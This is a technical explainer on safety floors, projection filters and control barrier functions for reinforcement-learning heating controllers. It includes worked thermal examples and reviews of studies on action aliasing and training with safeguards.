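The threshold also rises as equipment ages. Luo and colleagues note that chillers in cooling plants lose capacity over months or years as mineral scale, dirt and biofilm build up on their heat exchangers. If the example heater lost a quarter of its output, the house could be at most 18 °C warmer than outdoors, and the floor would stop holding the room at 17 °C once the outdoor temperature fell below −1 °C. Open windows can have a larger effect. If they double the heat loss, even a heater with its full output can't get the house above 12 °C when it is 0 °C outside.

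### Delays and faulty readings

Even a heater with enough power needs time to warm a house. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues define a component's time constant as the time it takes to complete 63.2% of its response to a sudden change. In the simple heat model, a house's time constant is R × C. If this house stores 8 kilowatt-hours per degree, its time constant is 16 hours.

Suppose an operator adds the 17 °C floor after the house has cooled to 12 °C, when the outside temperature is 0 °C. The setpoint rises at once, but the house takes about eight and a half hours to reach 17 °C with the heater at full power. The house also cools slowly when the weather turns cold. Starting from 17 °C on a −11 °C night, it takes about 11 hours to fall to 15 °C, so one cold night does much less harm than a cold week.

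A faulty sensor can leave the room cold without any sign of trouble. If the thermostat's sensor reads 3 °C too high, the heating holds the room at 14 °C while the logged setpoint and temperature are both 17 °C. A second sensor would reveal the error, but some disagreement between sensors is normal. Luo and colleagues point out that two correctly calibrated sensors in a plant may differ because they measure the water in slightly different places.

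### Harmful commands that pass the floor

Ceilings and rate limits stop setpoints that are too high or change too quickly, but harmful combinations of setpoints are harder to anticipate. The laboratory in the section on choosing a floor needed at least 300 litres per second of exhaust and 250 of supply air when occupied. If a controller proposes 300 of exhaust and 400 of supply, both values satisfy their floors, but the extra 100 litres per second of air leaks into the corridor, carrying any fumes with it. Projection can prevent this only if someone has specified that exhaust must exceed supply.

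### How often state limits fail

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) simulated a year of heating and cooling in eight small houses in Ben Guerir, Morocco. Every ten minutes, a controller chose a heating setpoint between 15 and 23 °C and a cooling setpoint between 23 and 30 °C for each house. The study compared a rule-based controller with two trained by reinforcement learning, one with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and one with soft actor-critic (SAC). All three had the same setpoint limits.

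| Controller | Time with at least one house outside 20–26 °C | Energy used in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 46.6% | 8,330 kWh |
| PPO | 15.4% | 8,126 kWh |
| SAC | 37.8% | 6,034 kWh |

The setpoint limits didn't keep the houses in the comfort range. These figures can't show how much of the problem came from the equipment, because the lowest permitted heating setpoint was 5 °C below the comfort range, and a higher floor might have prevented some of the cold hours. The measure is also strict in that one house outside the range counts as a violation for all eight. Under SAC, the worst results came from a 16 m² house with eight occupants, whose body heat warmed it faster than the controller accounted for.

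In the real cooling plants run by the DeepMind, Google and Trane team, readings stayed within the 24 state constraints most of the time, about as often as under the conventional controller. Luo and colleagues found it impossible to guarantee that future readings would stay within limits, because the weather is partly unpredictable and some actions have lasting effects. Facility managers accepted small violations. A change in the water-flow setpoint takes effect within about five minutes, but other limits required the controller to plan several steps ahead.

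The safety margin was also modest. The test from the first section, μ + ασ ≤ u, weights the ten networks' disagreement σ by α, which the team set to 1. If forecast errors followed a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a command that only just passed this test would still break the limit about 16% of the time. Setting α to 2 would cut that to about 2%, but would discard more commands that save energy.

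Most commands are probably not that close to a limit, but saving energy tends to push them there. Luo and colleagues describe periods when the controller tried to keep the supply water as warm as its 45 °F limit allowed. The ten networks were also trained on the same plant's records, so a fault in those records can cause similar errors in all their forecasts, and their disagreement then stays small even though the forecast is wrong.

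### Safety layers on stratospheric balloons

Loon, a sister company of Google, used balloons to bring internet access to poorly connected areas until it closed in 2021. The balloons could not propel themselves sideways, so the controller steered by moving them to an altitude where the wind blew in a useful direction. Each balloon carried a buoyant gas and air as ballast. An electric pump added air to make the balloon sink, and releasing air made it rise.

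Loon trained a reinforcement-learning controller on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight, according to *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020). The company first flew it in July 2019 above Peru, near a second balloon that used the older, hand-written controller. A longer test over the Pacific lasted 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours. The goal was to keep several balloons within 50 km of a fixed location, and the learned controller kept its balloons in range more often and used less power than the older one. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido et al.) also reports that it outperformed Loon's previous algorithm.

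The controller's commands went through what Candido calls a safety assurance layer, meant to ensure the balloon always flew safely. He doesn't say how often the layer changed a command. The test was also too short to establish that critical failures are rare. Even 3,000 hours without one would only rule out, at 95% confidence, rates above about one per 1,000 hours, or one every six weeks of flight. Loon's balloons typically stayed up for hundreds of days.

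Greaves and Castro (2022) released the Balloon Learning Environment, a public simulator based on this work. Its documentation describes what safety layers achieve more cautiously than Candido does. It lists four critical failures: running out of power, flying too low, and too much or too little pressure in the balloon. Safety layers protect only partially against each of them, and according to the documentation, critical failures can still happen in extreme conditions.

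*High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator whose power layer blocks the pump when the battery falls below 2.5% of its capacity and keeps it blocked until the charge is back above 5%. The gap between the two values stops the pump from switching on and off around a single threshold. The simulator's altitude bounds are 15.4 and 19.1 km.

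The reason the power rule can't prevent a flat battery is in the battery equation that Pasetsky and colleagues give:

change in stored energy = solar power − power for other equipment − power for the pump

Blocking the pump removes the last term. At night the solar term is also zero, but the communications equipment keeps drawing power. Suppose that equipment would drain a full battery in 40 hours. The last 2.5% then lasts one hour, so if sunrise is three hours away, the balloon runs out of power even though the layer worked as designed. With the pump blocked, the balloon also can't use it to descend, so protecting the battery can make it harder to satisfy other limits.

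The layer acts hours after the decisions that mattered. Greaves and Castro write that using too much power early in the night leaves little ability to manoeuvre before dawn. Some learned controllers prepared for this by descending in the afternoon, while the solar panels could still power the pump. Pasetsky and colleagues built a controller that explicitly plans for the battery. Its penalty for low charge starts to rise at around 10%, well above the cutoff, and it penalizes an almost empty battery as much as being 50 km from the target. In simulation, it kept balloons in range 24% more than the learned controller Loon had flown over the Pacific. That figure measures navigation, not safety, but it shows that a controller can take a limit into account early without performing badly.

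The balloon keeps its shape because the pressure inside is higher than outside. This difference also depends on the weather, because cold gas exerts less pressure. Loon (2017) warned in a technical note that on a cold enough night at a low enough altitude, the difference always falls to zero, even in a healthy balloon. A minimum altitude can help, but a fixed one would have to be high enough for the coldest night the balloon might encounter.

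### A set of states the system can stay inside

A guarantee about the physical system needs a set of acceptable states from which some permitted command always keeps the system inside the set. Control engineers call this a robust controlled invariant set. Ziadi and colleagues give a definition that looks one step ahead. A set K has this property if it contains only acceptable states and

for every x in K there is a u in U such that f(x, u, w) is in K for every w in W

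Here x is the current state, u is the command, and U is the set of permitted commands. The disturbance w is anything the controller doesn't choose, such as the weather, and W is the set of disturbances the guarantee covers. The function f gives the next state. Checking one step is enough because each step ends in a state from which another safe step exists.

Suppose the acceptable temperatures for the example house are 16 °C and above. At 16 °C, the 12-kilowatt heater can keep the house from cooling further only if the outdoor temperature is at least 16 − 24 = −8 °C. So "16 °C and above" is an invariant set if W includes nothing colder than −8 °C. If W extends to −11 °C, the set is not invariant, and the highest minimum any software could guarantee is 13 °C.

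An acceptable state can also lie outside every invariant set. Suppose the boiler has to stay off for two hours after each shutdown, and it is −8 °C outside. Switching it off when the house is at 17 °C breaks no limit at that moment, but the house then cools to about 14 °C before the boiler can restart. To stay above 16 °C, the house has to be at least 19.2 °C when the boiler switches off. The safe set therefore has to be defined by both the temperature and the time left before the boiler can restart. The two-hour rule for chillers in the cooling plants created the same problem.

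### Filters that enforce the set

A safety filter checks each proposed command against such a set while the system runs. One common kind uses a control barrier function, a function h(x) that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. The filter accepts a command only if, for every disturbance in W,

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(present state)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the proposed command fails the test, the filter sends the nearest command that passes. The condition lets the system approach the edge of the set, but only at a limited rate, and never lets it cross.

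For the house, h can be the room temperature minus 16 °C. With γ = 0.25 and one decision an hour, the room may lose at most a quarter of its remaining margin each hour. If the learned controller sets the heating power directly, the filter enforces these minimums:

| Room temperature | Minimum heat if it may be −8 °C outside | Minimum heat if it may be −11 °C outside |
|---|---|---|
| 24 °C | 0 kW | 1.5 kW |
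| 22 °C | 3 kW | 4.5 kW |
| 20 °C | 6 kW | 7.5 kW |
| 18 °C | 9 kW | 10.5 kW |
| 16 °C | 12 kW | 13.5 kW (impossible) |

For example, when the house is at 20 °C and the worst-case outdoor temperature is −8 °C, it loses 14 kilowatts. With 6 kilowatts of heating, the net loss is 8 kilowatts, which cools the house by one degree in an hour and reduces its margin from 4 °C to 3 °C. In the last column, once the room is below 17 °C, the filter's condition requires more heat than the heater can deliver.

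These minimums resemble the limits of Di Natale and colleagues, which also rise as a room gets colder. Engineers set those limits by choosing two temperature thresholds, whereas the filter derives its minimums from a model of the house and the worst weather it has to withstand.

A predictive safety filter checks a longer sequence. It uses the model to simulate the proposed command, then looks for a series of backup commands that would bring the system into a known safe set without breaking a limit on the way. If it finds one, it accepts the proposal and stores the backup plan. Otherwise it carries out the backup plan from the previous step. For the boiler that must stay off for two hours, the filter would reject a shutdown at 17 °C and accept one at 20 °C.

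*Empowering Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with CommonPower* (Eichelbeck, 2024) introduces software for controlling power systems. One of CommonPower's safety layers uses projection to correct a learned controller's actions when they break the equipment's constraints.

The guarantee from either kind of filter depends on the accuracy of its model. Suppose the example house actually loses 0.6 kilowatts per degree because of a draught, while the filter's model assumes 0.5. When it is −8 °C outside, the model predicts that full power will hold the house at 16 °C, but the house settles at 12 °C. Engineers can add the uncertainty about heat loss to W, which makes the guarantee more trustworthy but the filter more restrictive. A simple floor has a narrower guarantee, which still holds despite the draught because it doesn't rely on any prediction about the house.

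### A certificate for eight simulated houses

Ziadi and colleagues tried to prove, after training, that a learned controller would always keep their eight houses between 20 and 26 °C. They checked the controller once, then ran it without a filter or further corrections.

For this test they retrained the PPO controller with 99% of the reward's weight on comfort, then certified the retrained version. The 15.4% violation rate and the 2.4% energy saving over the rules are from the controller before retraining.

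Their proof extends recorded behaviour to nearby states. A Lipschitz constant is the most that an output can change per unit of change in an input. If the controller and the houses have known constants, and every possible state is close to a recorded one, then the next temperature can differ from a recorded temperature by at most some amount r. Ziadi and colleagues add up the contributions from four sources:

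| Source of difference from the record | Contribution to r |
|---|---|
| Present temperatures | 0.372 °C |
| Other state variables, such as humidity and occupancy | 0.277 °C |
| The controller's response | 0.332 °C |
| Disturbances | 0.016 °C |
| Total | 0.997 °C |

The certified margin of 2.003 °C is half the width of the comfort range, 3 °C, minus r. It only means that r is small compared with the comfort range, not that the houses will stay 2 °C away from their limits. The theorem also requires every recorded temperature to be at least r inside the range, or between about 21 and 25 °C. As evidence, Ziadi and colleagues cite a year of temperatures that stayed between 20 and 26 °C, which is weaker than the theorem requires.

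The larger problem is how well the recorded states cover the possible ones. The estimate of how close unrecorded states are to recorded ones is the largest distance between any recorded state and its nearest recorded neighbour. This works only if the records leave no gaps. Suppose the recorded temperatures were 20.00, 20.01, 24.00 and 24.01 °C. Each has a neighbour 0.01 °C away, but 22 °C is almost 2 °C from the nearest. With 84 state variables, gaps are very likely. The records came from a simulation with a typical year's weather, so the states reached in an exceptional heatwave could easily fall into a gap.

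The constants for the houses are the largest values found in the data, so the true ones may be larger. Ziadi and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends on these estimates and on the conditions the data cover. It also applies to only one set of network weights. Luo and colleagues retrained their controller every day, so they would have needed a new certificate of this kind every day.

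## What does a floor do to the learned model behind it?

A floor changes the commands that reach the equipment but not the model's parameters or preferences. If nobody retrains the model, a controller that proposes 12 °C on mild nights will keep proposing it with the floor in place. If the model keeps learning, the floor also changes what it learns, sometimes for the worse.

### What a good record shows

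Suppose the example house goes through a month with a 17 °C floor and nobody complains. The controller proposed 720 setpoints, one per hour. If the floor raised seven of them, the model chose the other 713, and the lack of complaints is evidence that it chooses well in that kind of weather. If the floor raised 600, the model chose only 120. A mechanical thermostat fixed at 17 °C would have done the same job for the other 600 hours, so the lack of complaints is mostly evidence that the floor worked.

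Even the better record covers only the conditions of that month. If the energy price rises, the best setpoint in the earlier cost formula falls, and a floor that never bound can start to bind all the time. Rare binding can also matter more than its rate suggests. One hour in a hundred is about 88 hours a year, and if they all fall in one cold spell, the floor holds up the setpoint for three and a half days in a row.

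The floor affects the logged proposals. It keeps the room near 17 °C, so the model's next proposal is a response to a 17 °C room. Without the floor, the room might cool to 14 °C, where one model would propose 20 °C and another would propose an even lower setpoint. An engineer can't distinguish these two models from a log recorded with the floor in place.

### Lowering the floor or moving the model

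When an operator removes a floor that binds often, the model's own setpoint takes effect at once, but the room cools slowly. If the model outputs 12 °C and it is 0 °C outside, the example house takes about 14 hours to cool from 17 °C to 12 °C. An engineer who removes the floor at 9 am and checks at 3 pm finds the house at 14.6 °C and still cooling.

Lowering the floor in small steps is safer, but the results of one step are little guide to the next. Suppose 500 of the 600 proposals below the floor were 12 °C and the other 100 were 16.8 °C. If the floor is lowered to 16.5 °C, the 100 proposals of 16.8 °C pass unchanged, and the thermostat receives 16.5 °C in the other 500 hours. A comfortable month at this setting is weak evidence for removing the floor, because the house has still never run at 12 °C. The log of proposed setpoints gives much better warning because it records the 12 °C proposals.

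Moving the model to another building can accidentally remove the floor if the first site enforced it in its building management system, because engineers copy only the model. The new site then receives a controller whose good record depended on a floor it no longer has. The site's own limits may be too low to help, since the simulated office in *ThermoLLM* accepted heating setpoints down to 12 °C.

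### Proposals that earn the same reward

A model that keeps learning has a different problem, because its reward doesn't distinguish between proposals below the floor. With a floor of 17 °C, the thermostat receives 17 °C whether the controller proposes 10 °C or 16 °C. The house behaves the same way in both cases, so the reward is the same, even though 10 °C was the worse proposal.

The earlier formula, cost = e × s + w × (s − 20)², shows how this affects learning. Here s is the applied setpoint and e is 1.

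| Proposed setpoint | Applied setpoint | Cost if w = 0.05 | Cost if w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 17 °C | 17.45 | 19.25 |
| 16 °C | 17 °C | 17.45 | 19.25 |
| 17 °C | 17 °C | 17.45 | 19.25 |
| 18 °C | 18 °C | 18.20 | 19.00 |
| 19 °C | 19 °C | 19.05 | 19.25 |

With the low comfort weight, a learner that starts at 18 °C lowers its proposals until they reach 17 °C. Below 17 °C the cost does not change, so random errors in training can move the proposals anywhere.

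With the higher weight, the best setpoint is 18 °C. But a learner that starts at 10 °C and tries 9 °C and 11 °C gets a cost of 19.25 every time, so it has no signal for which way to move. The floor protects the occupants from a 10 °C house but also keeps the learner from finding the setpoint that would suit them best.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this effect action aliasing and give a formal account of it for projection in general. Let U be the set of permitted actions in the present state x, and let b be a point on its boundary. They assume that U is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two permitted actions stays inside it. The normal cone at b is the set of directions that point straight out of U from b:

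N(b) = all n such that n · (u − b) ≤ 0 for every u in U

Projection sends every proposal of the form b + ζn, with ζ > 0, to the same action b. The system then moves to the same next state and earns the same reward. If q(x, u) is the total future reward expected after action u, it follows that

q(x, b + ζn) = q(x, b)

For a single floor, b is 17 °C and the only outward direction is down, so the formula covers every proposal below 17 °C.

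With two setpoints, the learner may lose only part of the information. In the university building from the section on control systems, the heating setpoint could not exceed 72 °F and had to stay at least 1 °F below the cooling setpoint. If a controller proposes 75 °F for heating and 76 °F for cooling, projection lowers the heating setpoint to 72 °F and leaves the cooling setpoint unchanged. The learner can still evaluate 76 °F for cooling, but it can't compare 75 °F with 80 °F for heating, because both would become 72 °F.

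The problem is worse at corners, where both setpoints are at their limits. Projection turns proposals of (75, 70), (74, 71) and (80, 73) all into 72 °F for heating and 73 °F for cooling. A wedge of proposals around such a corner earns the same reward, so the learner gets no guidance on either setpoint.

Markgraf and colleagues illustrate the damage with a simulated four-rotor drone in one fixed state. They trained a network to predict the value of each action, then improved a proposed action in 50 small steps. Without a safeguard, the proposal moved to the best action, which was safe. With projection in place during training, it settled on an unsafe action, and the projected version of that action was not the best safe action. The demonstration covers only one state, but it shows that a safeguard can leave a model proposing unsafe actions it would otherwise have learned to avoid.

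### Two ways to train with a safeguard

Many learned controllers have two parts. The actor, or policy, proposes an action, and the critic predicts the total future reward. Training adjusts the actor to increase the reward that the critic predicts.

Engineers can treat the floor as part of the environment. With a 17 °C floor, a proposed setpoint of 10 °C then has the same effect as one of 17 °C. The training algorithm needs no changes, and any theoretical guarantees it has still apply. The critic scores the proposed setpoints, so an accurate critic gives every setpoint below the floor the same score, which leaves the actor no gradient to follow there.

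Alternatively, they can treat the safeguard as the last step of the policy. The critic then scores only applied setpoints, and training passes gradients back through the projection to the proposed setpoint. With a floor of 17 °C, the applied setpoint is max(17, p), where p is the proposed setpoint. This function has a slope of 1 when p is above 17 °C and 0 when p is below it, so no training signal reaches the proposal when the floor binds.

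Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable performance is the same under both arrangements. They also show that some algorithms, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), make identical updates under both. These algorithms sample actions from a learned distribution and use a critic that scores states instead of actions.

For algorithms with a deterministic policy, the effect of the floor depends on where it is applied. The slope below the floor is exactly zero if the floor is part of the policy. If it is part of the environment, the slope is flat only to the extent that the critic has learned it, and an imperfect critic may retain a slope that happens to help.

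Markgraf and colleagues compared the two on four simulated tasks using TD3, a single-action algorithm. In the building task, a controller ran a heat pump and a battery, and the safeguard kept the indoor temperature between 18 and 24 °C. The reward combined electricity cost with the distance from a preferred temperature. In the navigation task, the controller steered a point around three obstacles. The other two tasks were balancing a pendulum and balancing the quadrotor. The return is the total reward in one test episode. Returns closer to zero are better here, but they are not comparable between tasks.

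| Task | Return, safeguard in environment | Return, safeguard in policy | Corrections per episode, environment | Corrections per episode, policy | Computing time, policy relative to environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | 0.01 | 4.1 | 6.0 times |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | 194 | 200 | 12.0 times |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | 84 | 82 | 3.6 times |
| Building | −16.1 | −26.5 | 17 | 23 | 12.3 times |

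Treating the safeguard as part of the environment rather than the policy gave better results on three of the four tasks and took far less computation. Each result comes from seven training runs, which varied widely, partly because several runs with the safeguard in the policy never converged. In the building task, the standard deviations of the returns for the two approaches were about 9 and 19.

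The correction counts are more useful for judging the model. For the building controllers with the safeguard in the policy, the count stayed close to 23, which suggests that the safeguard corrected nearly every command. These trained controllers had not learned to stay within the limits by themselves.

### Corrections for Q-learning and policy gradients

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) studies whether a learner can still find the best safe behaviour when projection changes its actions. Its first case is Q-learning, which estimates Q, the total future cost of each action in each state, and picks the action with the lowest estimate. The paper shows that projecting this action onto the safe set generally does not give the best safe action.

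One reason is that the action nearest to a forbidden optimum need not be the best permitted one. Suppose a controller chooses a room setpoint a and a supply-air temperature b, and the true cost is

Q = (a − 16)² + 10 × (b − a − 4)²

The cost is lowest at a = 16 °C and b = 20 °C. A 17 °C floor on the room setpoint, a, raises it to 17 °C but leaves b at 20 °C, the value chosen for a 16 °C room. This pair has a cost of 11. Raising b to 21 °C would reduce the cost to 1, the lowest possible with the floor.

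Extrapolation error is another reason, because a learner trained under a 17 °C floor never observes the house at a 12 °C setpoint. In the earlier table with w = 0.25, the best setpoint is 18 °C, with a cost of 19. If the learner wrongly estimates a cost of 15 at 12 °C, it proposes 12 °C, and the floor raises the setpoint to 17 °C, where the cost is 19.25. The error can't cool the house below the floor, but it makes the learner reject 18 °C even though it estimated that cost correctly.

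The remedy of Gros and colleagues is to search for the lowest Q only among permitted actions. The same restriction has to apply when the learner updates its estimates:

new target for Q = present cost + γ × lowest Q among permitted actions in the next state

Here γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later costs. Without the restriction, an underestimated cost at 12 °C would also distort the estimates for the states that lead up to it. If the estimates are accurate within the permitted set, the restricted search finds the best safe action despite any errors outside the set. The DeepMind, Google and Trane controller restricted its search in the same way.

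Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of comparing Q values. For a policy that outputs one definite action, Gros and colleagues derive the correct adjustment as

gradient = average of [∇π × M × ∇A]

The term ∇π is how the proposal changes with the network's parameters, and ∇A is how future cost changes with the applied action. The matrix M removes the part of the adjustment perpendicular to an active limit. For a single floor, M is 1 when the floor doesn't bind and 0 when it does.

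Leaving out M can make the proposals steadily worse. With w = 0.05, the slope of the cost at the applied setpoint of 17 °C is 1 + 2 × 0.05 × (17 − 20) = 0.7, so a lower setpoint would reduce the cost. The uncorrected learner lowers its proposal from 16 °C to 15 °C. The thermostat stays at 17 °C, so the slope is still 0.7 and the learner lowers its proposal again. Without a floor, it would stop at 10 °C, because going lower would lose more in comfort than it saved in energy. With the floor, nothing stops it, and its proposals can fall below 10 °C.

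Including M prevents this drift by setting the adjustment to zero. This removes the false signal but leaves the learner without a true one, so it doesn't move away from 16 °C in either direction. This is action aliasing again.

For policies that draw actions at random, the difficulty is that projection moves many proposals to the same value. If the proposals follow a bell curve around 16 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, a 17 °C floor means the thermostat receives exactly 17 °C about 84% of the time. The usual formula requires a smooth probability for each applied action, which doesn't exist at 17 °C. Gros and colleagues show that the learner should use the probability of the proposed action with the outcome of the applied one, so it needs records of both actions.

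Random proposals also reduce the aliasing. In the same example, about 16% of proposals exceed 17 °C and provide data on what happens there. If the bell curve is centred on 10 °C, almost none do.

These results are mathematical, and Gros and colleagues tested only the random-policy version, on a simple simulated system with two state variables. The results establish which updates are unbiased, but not how much the corrections matter in a building.

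### Replacing, projecting and masking

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared projection with two other ways to keep a learner from taking forbidden actions. Replacement swaps a forbidden action for a permitted one, chosen either at random or by a fallback controller. Masking lets the learner choose only from permitted actions.

The tests used a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. None of the safeguarded controllers broke a safety limit. Controllers trained without a safeguard still broke limits after their training had levelled off, so removing the floor during training does not fix a bad policy.

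On the quadrotor, replacing forbidden actions with random permitted ones earned the highest average reward and needed fewer corrections than projection. A likely reason is that random replacements expose the learner to the whole permitted range, while projection repeatedly exposes it to the edge. In a house with a 17 °C floor and a 23 °C ceiling, random replacement would change a proposed setpoint of 12 °C to a random one between 17 and 23 °C. That might be acceptable in a simulator, but few occupants would tolerate it.

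Krasowski and colleagues also compared what the learner should record after a correction. It can store the proposed action, the applied action, both as separate examples, or the proposed action with a penalty subtracted from the reward. For one of the five algorithms, a version of PPO with a fixed list of actions, the pendulum results under projection were:

| What the learner recorded | Mean reward | Share of steps corrected in testing |
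|---|---|---|
| Applied action | −0.52 | 28% |
| Proposed action | −0.15 | 3% |
| Both | −0.09 | 0% |
| Proposed action with a penalty | −0.14 | 0% |

PPO assumes that its training examples come from its current policy. Actions supplied by the safeguard break that assumption, which explains the poor results in the first row. Averaged over all five algorithms on the quadrotor, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections under both projection and replacement. Recording the applied action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, where the substitute can be far from anything the policy would have chosen.

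The benchmark is a limited guide to buildings because in both tasks the safe region surrounds the target, so staying safe and performing well mostly coincide. An energy-saving heating controller, by contrast, is rewarded for lowering its setpoint toward the floor.

Masking avoids action aliasing, but it makes the model harder for engineers to judge. If the search never considers setpoints below 17 °C, the log contains no proposals of 12 °C, and a tendency toward lower setpoints shows up only as a long run of choices at exactly 17 °C. If someone later widens the range, the model's first choices in the new part will be based on extrapolation.

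### Penalties for corrected proposals

A penalty gives the learner a reason to prefer 16 °C to 10 °C. The usual form subtracts an amount that grows with the gap between the two setpoints:

reward for learning = reward − v × (proposed − applied)²

With v = 1 and a floor of 17 °C, a proposal of 16 °C loses 1 point and one of 10 °C loses 49. This difference now gives the learner a direction in which to adjust its proposals. Because the penalty is part of the reward, it also discourages actions that lead to corrections later.

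The penalty changes the learner's objective, however, and the new objective can be worse. In the TD3 tests of Markgraf and colleagues with the safeguard in the environment, the heaviest of four penalty weights had these effects:

| Task | Corrections per episode without penalty | With penalty | Return without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.01 | 0 | −11.5 | −45.5 |
| Quadrotor | 194 | 46 | −49.4 | −42.8 |
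| Navigation | 84 | 97 | −34.2 | −48.1 |
| Building | 17 | 0 | −16.1 | −20.9 |

On the quadrotor, the penalty improved both measures. On the pendulum, there were almost no corrections to remove, and performance fell sharply. In the navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to the obstacles, the controller performed worse and needed more corrections.

The building result is the most relevant to floors. The controller learned to stay within 18 to 24 °C without help, but its combined score for cost and comfort got worse. The safeguard made no corrections in those tests, so the penalties themselves can't explain the lower score. The controller may have scored lower because it stayed further from its limits than necessary. The loss is uncertain, though, because it is smaller than the spread between runs. With A2C, the same penalty cut the building's corrections from 17.5 to 2.2 per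 episode, and the return improved slightly, from −14.1 to −13.4.

When the safeguard is part of the policy, subtracting a penalty from the reward doesn't help, because the zero slope still blocks the signal. Developers instead add the squared gap to the quantity that training minimizes. This moves a proposal from 10 °C up to 17 °C but no further, even if 18 °C would be better. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts all future penalties from the proposed action, which can move proposals past the floor into the permitted range.

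A penalty teaches the learner where the floor is but not why a cold house is harmful. If the operator raises the floor from 17 °C to 18 °C for a frail resident, the model will keep proposing 17 °C until further training corrects it. A higher comfort weight would address both the floor's position and the reason for it.

### False entries in the training log

In the Indiana house trial, Mulayim and colleagues found that logging unexecuted commands as executed corrupts later learning. Their reinforcement-learning controller refitted its model of the house every midnight, so a day of false entries could affect the next day's plans.

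Suppose it is 0 °C outside the example house. In half of the logged hours, the controller proposed 20 °C and the room was at 20 °C. In the other half, it proposed 12 °C, the floor raised this to 17 °C, and the room was at 17 °C. If the log holds only the proposals, an eight-degree cut in the setpoint appears to cool the room by just three degrees.

A straight line fitted to these records predicts that the room will be 0.375 °C cooler for each degree the setpoint drops. If the controller's target is 18 °C, it calculates a setpoint of 20 − 2 / 0.375, or about 14.7 °C. The floor raises this to 17 °C, so the room ends up a degree colder than the target. Without the floor, the room would settle at about 14.7 °C because the records were wrong, even though the controller's target was sensible.

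An operator's override or a lost connection can cause the same error unless the software logs the setpoint it reads back from the equipment.

Whether to record the proposed or the applied setpoint depends on what the model is meant to describe. A model of the house alone needs the applied setpoint. Some learners do well when they record the proposed one because they treat the floor as part of their environment and learn how the house and the floor behave together. Such a model becomes wrong when the floor changes. A log that holds both setpoints can be used to train either kind of model.

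### Testing the model without its floor

The most direct way to learn what the model would do alone is to switch off the floor in a simulator and run the model through a range of weather. The room temperature matters as well as the number of low proposals, because a house barely cools if the model proposes 12 °C for one hour and then 20 °C, but cools a good deal if it proposes 16 °C for a week.

Markgraf and colleagues left the safeguard on in their tests, but their correction counts give a partial answer. In the building task, a controller with the safeguard in its policy and the second critic had the best average return, −12.6, but the safeguard still corrected it 11.7 times per episode. The controller trained with the heavy penalty scored −20.9 and needed no corrections. Choosing by score alone would therefore favor the controller that depends on its safeguard, for which removing the safeguard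 would be riskiest.

A count of zero doesn't prove that the model is safe on its own either. The safeguard kept the building within its limits throughout training, so the model had little chance to learn how to recover from outside them. Krasowski and colleagues note that learners trained without a safeguard may learn a system better in some cases, because they have tried unsafe actions. A useful test therefore starts some runs with the building already at 12 °C, as it might be after a boiler failure, and checks whether the model warms it up.
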